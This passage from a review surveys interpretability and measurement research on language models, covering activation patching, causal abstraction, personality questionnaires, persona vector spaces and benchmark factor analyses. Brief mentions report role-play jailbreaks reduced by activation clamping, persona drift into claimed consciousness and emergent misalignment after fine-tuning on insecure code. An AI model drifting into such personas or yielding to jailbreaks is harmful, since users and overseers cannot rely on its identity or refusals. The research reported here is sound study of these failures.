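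Both teams were therefore right about individual neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later explained part of the result. It proves that, for any finite group, an idealised form of training almost surely leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation and, within it, to functions of the form a·ρ(g)b. The proof applies to networks that square the neurons' inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair of elements. It doesn't require *b* to stay in place under any shuffle, so it explains the representations better than it explains the cosets.

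### What the verified bounds added

Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its scores for wrong ones. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the largest possible difference is too small to change the answer, the real network must be right too.

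A vague explanation gives a weak guarantee, because the program must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open. For 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy, and the ρ-set account guaranteed 50.4% on average. The ρ-set guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. It took 0.75 seconds to compute. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds and showed that the true average accuracy was 100%.

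In many of the networks without a useful guarantee, the vector *a* varied between neurons that should have shared it, or some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. Yet the neurons in all 100 networks were concentrated on cosets and on single representations, so neither earlier description would have revealed the problem. The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues accept that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a program.

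They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore predict the effects of several interventions and still be wrong about the network.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

A common intervention is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on one input with its activity on another. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part seems to carry the relevant information. To patch along one direction *v* of length one, researchers change the activation vector *h* to

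h + (h′·v − h·v)v,

where h′ is the vector for the other input.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can mislead. In their simplest example, a network copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units. The hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The table shows what happens if *x* is 1 and we patch in values from an input of 5.

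| Direction patched | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching along their combined direction uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, opening a normally dormant pathway to the output.

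Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John handed some milk to". The right answer is Mary, the name that has occurred only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries the order of the two names. Patching along the best direction in the MLP block of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although earlier research had found that block to be unimportant for this task.

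The reduction was only 13.5% without the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output. Replacing the block's entire activity slightly increased the preference for the right name. Another search found a direction with an even stronger effect when the block's weights were replaced with random ones. In the residual stream, however, patching along one direction reversed the preference on average, and removing the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads made little difference.

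### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit of the three-unit network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Without the part that the output weights ignore, the patch produced 1.8 instead of 5, so that direction failed the test too.

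This calculation leaves a vector shorter than length one. If we rescale it, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in the small network depends on the choice of axes. We could describe its hidden layer using perpendicular axes along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The first, the "illusory" direction, then carries the whole signal. The second has no effect on the output, and the third is always zero. They argue that a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix activity from two separate parts of the model, the MLP block and the residual stream.

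In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that reliably shifts the preference by almost half is important. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply carry the answer to that one example.

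Replacing the whole MLP block gives the best evidence that the block doesn't normally carry the order of the names, because this test doesn't depend on any choice of axes. Two signals in the block might usually cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in every MLP block between two components that communicate, and it is unlikely that all these blocks contain cancelling signals. The patch does show that the direction can influence the answer, which may be enough for controlling the model but not for understanding how it normally works.

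### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

An explanation may not be unique even when every intervention has the effect it predicts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

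They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, giving more than 45,000 in total.

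Interventions didn't show which decomposition was right. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network so that every patch had the predicted effect, and these included matches for both algorithms.

The number of circuit interpretations grew with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, unlike in the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries.

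These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could compute the same thing twice. The OR and AND interpretations of the example neuron are also both compatible with a fuller description, in which the neuron counts how many inputs are 1. ρ-sets reconcile cosets and representations in a similar way. But nobody has shown that most of the 45,000 interpretations can be combined like this.

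### When the map does the computing

To test by intervention whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activation vectors to the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a linear map, but the general theory, called causal abstraction, doesn't require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can match any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

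Two of the conditions help to explain why. Together they let the map do the computing that the researcher attributes to the network. The first is that different inputs produce different activation vectors, so a flexible enough map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and store the result in one coordinate. The second is that every output is reachable from some activation vector. When a researcher changes the stored value, the map can convert the result back into a vector that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

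Sutter and colleagues also saw this in practice. They tested language models on the task with Mary and John, and found maps that gave the predicted output for 100% of patches in models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On a different task, an earlier study had found that a small network's first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than its later layers. That difference disappeared with more flexible maps.

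### Restrictions that make a causal test informative

Researchers therefore have to limit the map before they start searching. Allowing only linear maps prevents this trivial success, but the test may then miss a real algorithm if the network doesn't store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

A linear map is also not enough, since the misleading patches in GPT-2 used only a single direction. Random networks are also a useful null model. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so a map's complexity can be informative even when its accuracy is not.

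The reply's advice to fit the map on many examples and test it on new ones guards against directions that only carry one answer. It wouldn't have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2, which Makelov and colleagues had already tested on sentences with new names and wording. To expose it, they had to replace the whole block and remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. Researchers who want to know where a model normally keeps some information should therefore check that the effect of patching a direction doesn't depend on activity the model never produces on its own.

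Several explanations may still pass all these tests. A guarantee like the one for S₅ is a stricter test, because anything the explanation doesn't specify weakens the guarantee. But even for S₅, which has only 14,400 pairs of inputs, the best explanation gave a useful guarantee for only about half of the networks.

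## Are personality traits in the model or in the questionnaire?

Researchers can also look for structure in a chat model without examining its internal workings, by giving it a personality questionnaire. The items are the descriptors, and the traits come from how the answers vary together. Psychologists find traits in people the same way, using factor analysis. This method allows a free change of coordinates, much like the one Cain described for hidden layers.

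### Factors and their rotation

Factor analysis explains the correlations between many items by a few unobserved quantities called factors. The basic model is

X = λW + ε.

Here X lists a respondent's answers, W lists the respondent's scores on the factors, and ε covers everything else that affects each answer. The entries of λ are called loadings. If the items are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, each loading is the correlation between an item and a factor.

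Rotating the factors doesn't change the fit, because λW = (λR)(R⁻¹W) for any rotation R. The table shows four items before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Item | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Outgoing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Tidy | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Punctual | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

To predict the correlation between two items, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. The loadings before and after the rotation both predict a correlation of 0.64 between "talkative" and "outgoing", and 0 between "talkative" and "tidy". Before the rotation, the factors look like sociability and orderliness. Afterwards, one is a general factor shared by all four items and the other contrasts the two pairs.

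Analysts therefore need a rule for choosing the rotation. A common one, varimax, favours loadings that are either large or close to zero, which makes the factors easier to name. Other rules let the factors correlate.

The best-known human personality traits are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived these traits from decades of factor analysis of the words people use to describe one another. A researcher who gives a language model a Big Five questionnaire therefore uses descriptors that psychologists chose because they work well for people.

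### Early models and human questionnaires

Descriptors borrowed from human personality tests did not work well for early chat models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, its extraversion score is 4 on the first and, once reversed, 2 on the second, a gap of 2 points. The average gap was close to zero in a sample of about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and up to 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of the people but still within the human range.

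A habit of agreeing can also produce its own factor. If some respondents are more inclined than others to agree with every item, the reverse-scored items will correlate with each other, whatever traits they are meant to measure.

Sühr and colleagues then had the models complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times in each of several settings, mostly while playing different personas. In human data, varimax gives five components, each with high loadings for the items of one trait. None of the models showed this pattern.

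*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) tested whether the six expected factors could reproduce the correlations between items on a questionnaire for HEXACO, a rival system with six traits. The fit was mediocre even for people. For GPT-3.5 the calculation gave correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution.

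This result is hard to interpret because human personality factors describe differences between people. Peereboom and colleagues collected about 400 sets of answers from each model, varying only the setting that controls randomness. This is more like testing one person 400 times than testing 400 people. They acknowledge that they had to assume a model resembles a population. Their study is a good reason not to interpret a model's scores as we would a person's, but it can't show whether models differ from one another in stable ways.

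### One component across 50 models

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models to study how the models differ. They reduced each questionnaire to one score and ran PCA on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second for 12.0%. If the scores were unrelated, the first component would account for about 8% by chance. Thirty-two of the scores had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the first component, including those for empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure.

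The scoring method may have strengthened this component. Instead of using the questionnaires' own scoring keys, it weighted each item by its loading on the first factor in the models' answers. Each score therefore emphasised whatever separated the models most on that questionnaire. If a single response habit affects all the questionnaires, this method can pick it up 45 times. The 47.1% is also a share of the variance in these scores, not in the answers to individual items.

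To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human. They built a score from the items on which the models disagreed less under this instruction, and it correlated with the component at 0.864. Separately, three people rated 289 items without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end of the component were more likely to endorse items about inner life and less likely to endorse socially desirable ones. The component may therefore combine two tendencies that a rotation could separate. Six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items correlated with the component.

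A model's scores for empathy and mindfulness are not separate findings about its personality, much as ability benchmarks that share a general factor are not independent measures. A model's maker doesn't determine its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all the models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

### Five factors that replicate

Questions written for people may be the wrong questions for AI models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 direct items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Another 60 items each described a scenario and offered four responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

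Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors for the direct items and chose the one with five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To check whether the factors replicated, Contreras analysed the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately. For each factor, the cosine between its loadings in the two halves was at least 0.957, above the 0.95 that researchers usually treat as enough to call two factors the same.

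Both halves used the same models, items and rotation rule, so their agreement mainly shows that the models answer consistently. Applying the same further rotation to both halves would give five other factors that replicate about equally well. Leaving out one developer's models at a time is a harder test. At least 90% of the items always stayed with their original factor, but the cosine for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models, so that factor depends partly on which models are in the sample.

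Direct and scenario items about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.067. Each tendency had only five scenario items, so some of the disagreement may be noise. But a stable trait should produce at least some agreement between the two formats.

Contreras also compared the models' self-reports with their behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation for verbosity was 0.40, with a wide margin of error.

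Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain the gap, because those ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with ratings by other language models. For responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the language models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). A researcher who used only language models as judges might have concluded that the questionnaire measured responsiveness well.

The five factors reliably describe how these models answer direct questions about themselves. They predict little of the models' behavior, except perhaps verbosity, and writing the questions specifically for chatbots did not fix this.

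### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can avoid self-reports by reading personality from activation vectors. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't fit the role, averaged the middle-layer activation vectors from the remaining answers, and ran PCA on the averages.

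In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The roles' positions on this component correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. The default Assistant, the character a chat model plays when nobody gives it a role, was close to one end of the first component but well away from both ends of each of the next nine.

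Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. To compute each trait's vector, they took the average activations under prompts that encouraged the trait and subtracted the average under prompts that discouraged it. The first component again seemed to measure similarity to the Assistant, with traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

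This structure appeared again with a different list of descriptors, which is better evidence than finding it again with a new random seed. But the two tests were not fully independent, because they used the same three models and Claude Sonnet 4 helped write both lists. The similarity between the two first components also depends largely on how the researchers interpreted the words at either end of each component.

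Some evidence doesn't depend on PCA. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average vector minus the average of the role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first role component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity, such as a human with years of work experience. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activations from falling below a threshold on the axis reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The axis therefore affects behaviour, whether or not it is the main way personas differ.

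Lu and colleagues recommend their definition over the first component because the first component may not match it in other models. They called the axis the "leading component" of persona space in the abstract of the January preprint of *The Assistant Axis*, but not in the abstract of the conference version.

The axis may predate chat training, since the first component in Gemma's base model had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's. But the base model was processing answers the chat model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text, as with the emotion vectors.

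### How many dimensions personas have

Lu and colleagues needed 4, 8 and 19 components in the three models to explain 70% of the variance between roles. These numbers depend on the list of roles. Suppose personas differ along three perpendicular directions, and a list has ten roles on each, five at each end and all equally far from the centre. Each direction then accounts for a third of the variance, so we need three components to reach 70%. If we add 30 more roles along the first direction, placed in the same way, its share rises to two thirds and two components are enough, although the model hasn't changed.

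A different list can also change the first component. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) includes personas defined by culture and writing style. Its first component runs from refusal to frustration, and its third from using emoji to using capital letters.

The number of persona vectors in a study limits how many independent directions it can find. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) analyses eight persona vectors, so their effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions they span, cannot exceed eight. The paper reports values between 1.85 and 3.74. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) used a much larger set in *PersonaManifold*, with about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters.

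| Study | Descriptors | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 275 roles | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 8 and 19 |
| Lu and colleagues | 240 traits | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 4 and 7 |
| *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* | 8 personas | Effective rank | 1.85 to 3.74 |
| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas | Components for 99% of variance | 200 to 500 |
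| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas | Intrinsic dimension | 15 to 23 |

The studies also used different models, so the list of personas isn't the only reason the results differ. But the last two rows describe the same vectors with different measures. Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions are available near each point, while PCA counts the directions needed for the whole set. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one but needs two principal components, and the gap can be much larger for a surface that curves through many dimensions. So "low-dimensional" means little unless we know which measure was used and which personas were on the list.

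Comparisons between models are safer if the list of personas stays the same. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. In the final layer, the insecure version had 10.5% fewer effective dimensions than the original, and the secure version lacked most of this drop. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only about half a percentage point. All three versions received the same personas, so the choice of list can't by itself explain the drop, although another list might give a larger or smaller one.

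### Human traits in activation vectors

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used 385 scales, such as "cowardly" to "brave", on which volunteers had rated fictional characters. For each scale, they had Qwen 2.5-7B write responses as characters from the two ends and subtracted one average activation vector from the other. They then calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated in the human ratings and in the model's vectors. The two sets of correlations correlated with each other at r = 0.77.

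Some of this agreement may come from the prompts, which named characters from the same ratings. On 220 traits that allowed a direct comparison, removing the names lowered the agreement from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far above chance.

The leading components matched social warmth and intellectual competence, two dimensions long known from research on how people judge one another. This result may be compatible with the Assistant Axis. An assistant is supposed to be both warm and competent, so the axis might lie between these two directions, like the general factor in the example with four items. Researchers could test this by checking whether the components from the two analyses span the same space in one model, instead of comparing them one at a time.

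These findings also fit the failure of the questionnaires. A model can learn from text that brave characters are rarely timid, and use this when it plays a character, without having a stable level of bravery itself.

### Claims about minds

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use persona space to propose two new answers to the question of which part of an AI system, if any, could count as a mind. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which the model stays in one region of persona space, so a large enough change of persona produces a new mind. On the model-persona view, conversations that enter the same region share a mind, which consists of the mechanisms behind that persona.

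Beckmann and Butlin describe the evidence that persona space has few dimensions as "promising but still limited", because it came from one study of 275 roles. The model-persona view also requires the space to contain separate regions, and a small number of principal components can't show that there are gaps between those regions.

They also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When they asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then took the activations stored from its earlier replies and shifted them towards the Assistant, and the model called itself a language model every time. This suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations, but it doesn't show that there is a boundary between personas.

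Anthropic's persona selection model is a broader theory in which an AI assistant is a character that the language model simulates. Anthropic's researchers are unsure how completely it explains assistants' behaviour.

Beckmann and Butlin expect a model that enters a region to resist leaving it. The conversations that Lu and colleagues recorded cast some doubt on this. The user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the message mattered more than the model's previous position. But users' messages also depend on what the model has just written, so the two influences are hard to separate. A better test would send the same message to copies of a model that start at different positions on the axis and measure how long the difference between them lasts.

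## Do benchmark scores and errors reveal kinds of ability and failure?

Researchers use scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, to infer which abilities models have, and they use the wrong answers to infer how models fail. These conclusions depend on the choice of tests, models and scales, even though benchmarks seem less open to interpretation than personality questionnaires because an answer to a maths problem is right or wrong.

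### The general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Such a component is often called general ability, partly because a higher score on any of the tests raises it.

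The first principal component of a set of standardised test scores is the weighted sum with the most variance. That variance is the sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all *i* and *j*, where the *w*s are the weights and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests *i* and *j*. If all the correlations are positive, replacing every negative weight with its absolute value can't make any term smaller. The component's weights must therefore all have the same sign, and the only empirical finding is how much of the variance it explains.

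Even the size mostly restates the average correlation. If twelve tests all correlate at 0.775, the first component's share is

(1 + 11 × 0.775) / 12 = 79.4%.

Zhu's correlations weren't all equal, but the average rank correlation was 0.79, so the component adds little to what they already show.

Principal components also include measurement error. Suppose one ability accounts for 77.5% of the variance in each of the twelve tests, and the rest is noise specific to that test. The first component is the average of the tests, which retains a twelfth of the noise variance, so its share of the total variance is 77.5% + 22.5%/12, or again 79.4%. With only two such tests, the component's share would be about 89%, although the ability would still account for 77.5% of the variance in each test.

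Factor analysis separates what the tests share from noise, but the analyst has to choose the number of factors. When Zhu extracted three, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. With only one factor, that share would have been 100% by definition. The share also depends on the scale, and rose to 94.5% when ranks were used instead of scores.

### One ability or a shared trend?

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate even if they don't measure a single ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Newer models would be better at nearly everything in either case. Epoch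 AI also notes that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that rose steadily with release date. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error for this change ranges from a small increase to a drop of 33 points. Release date probably explains some, but not all, of the general factor.

What remains may still not be a single ability, because models released at the same time differ in size and budget. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard seemed to be a proxy for model size. Kearns also argues that ability estimates from PCA ignore measurement error and fit the benchmarks too closely. In Kearns's own statistical model, size influences several abilities, which produce the scores with some error.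 With this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than those from PCA.

### Claudiness

The first principal component here has only positive weights. Every later component is at right angles to the first, so it must have both positive and negative weights and will always look like a trade-off between some tests and others.

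In Epoch AI's data, models scored high on the second component if they were stronger, relative to other models, at agent tasks such as using a computer than at video understanding and very difficult maths. The component was nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. A model can be high in Claudiness and still be better at maths than most others, as long as its lead on agent tasks is larger.

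Epoch AI describes the component as borderline significant. The analysis filled in its many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this by using only the available scores to estimate one ability number per model. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The two analyses share much of their data, but their agreement makes it more likely that the specialisation is real.

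Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents evidently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. But the component describes how one company's models differed from the others in this sample, so it might not appear if the Claude models were left out.

### Two verdicts on the same benchmarks

Zhu also asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling banking requests, measure anything that the other eight don't. Two standard checks gave conflicting results.

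The structural check estimates how many factors the data support. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, measured in units of one test's variance. Zhu kept a component only if its eigenvalue exceeded 95% of the eigenvalues from random, uncorrelated data.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Threshold from random data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.53 | 1.79 |
| Second | 0.91 | 1.57 |

Only one component passed, both before and after Zhu adjusted for release date. By this rule, the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

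For the predictive check, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. This small gain was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with less accurate methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks better than the average did. The result therefore suggests that one number doesn't capture everything about the whole set, but it doesn't show that economic work is a separate ability.

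The structural check is also stricter than it looks, because its random data have no general factor. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, so a first eigenvalue of 9.53 leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven, and a second component would need nearly two thirds of that to pass. If all the tests correlated equally, each of the eleven remaining eigenvalues would be about 0.22, so the second eigenvalue of 0.91 may well reflect further structure, or one or two unusually noisy tests. Simulated data with a single general factor would be a fairer null model.

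When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also loaded on that factor, and its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" would be a misleading name for the factor.

Earlier studies reported one, three or eight factors. Zhu attributes part of the disagreement to the rules for deciding how many factors to keep, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes it to test sets that cover too few aspects of ability. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 10 benchmarks. They then had models search boxes for hidden tokens, which showed a gap that a set of text-only benchmarks couldn't reveal. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.989 when text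 described the same situation.

### The spacing of an ability scale

Researchers who use a single ability score still have to decide how far apart to place the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure settles this, since a small difference in benchmark score can be a large difference in ability, or the reverse. Ho and colleagues assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and the distances on their scale depend on that assumption.

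The spacing can change a study's conclusions even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose four models have these scores on some task:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the task | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ability on scale A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability on scale B | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Scores on scale A barely rise after the second model, while scores on scale B rise by 0.1 for each unit of ability.

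This happened in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which studied how well models can convey concepts to one another in words, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each of 1,270 concepts, the paper plotted the results of 14 models against an ability index. It classified 884 concepts as still improving, 321 as having levelled off at a high level, and 65 as "bounded", meaning they had levelled off too low.

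As a check, they rebuilt the index as the first principal component of five sub-scores from the same ability test. The new index ranked the models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97), but 30% of the verdicts changed and only 12 concepts were still bounded. The four strongest models were now within 0.13 of each other instead of 0.42, which made it harder to tell a plateau from a slope. Keeping the original order but spacing the models equally changed 56% of the verdicts and gave 273 bounded concepts.

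The study's main claim about bounded concepts is that they tend to involve identity and social groups. This pattern was significant on the original index and with equal spacing, but not on the principal component. The study also found that concepts based on local text patterns level off early, and this held in all three cases.

### Sudden abilities

The choice of scale for the scores caused a longer dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If this is how abilities develop, it is hard to predict from small models what larger ones will be able to do.

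Part of the effect can come from giving credit only when the whole answer is correct. If an answer has ten tokens and the model's errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Between 0.80 and 0.99, a modest improvement per token takes the model from failing most questions to answering most of them correctly.

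Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. Larger test sets showed that small models scored above chance even on exact match. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

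One reply is that exact match is often the score that matters, since a program with one wrong token may not run. The table supports both sides, because accuracy per token can improve gradually while the model's usefulness changes quickly. A smooth curve isn't necessarily the true one either. When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.99, it increases by less than a quarter, but the error rate falls to a twentieth of what it was.

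In another reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token in ordinary text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. This result is harder to dismiss as an effect of the axis's scale, because stretching the axis can make a steep curve gentle but can't make equal scores differ.

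The 2023 paper therefore explains many of the early examples without ruling out real thresholds. Kearns still cites the dispute as a case where different metrics lead to conflicting conclusions about the same results. Performance also remains hard to predict with smoother scores. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice results depend on the probability a model gives to the specific wrong options offered, which is harder to predict than the probability it gives to the right answer.

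### Grouping tasks by who fails them

Wrong answers have no natural set of features either. An analyst can group the tasks that models fail by the text of the tasks, by which models fail them, or by what went wrong in each answer.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared two ways of describing 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks. One was an embedding of the task's text, and the other was a record of which of 18 models passed or failed it. At least one leading model had failed each task. Saban clustered the tasks using different mixtures of the two descriptions.

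| Weight on the text | Clusters | Clusters with tasks from several benchmarks | Tasks in no cluster | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failures only) | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% | 0.28 |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% | 0.09 |

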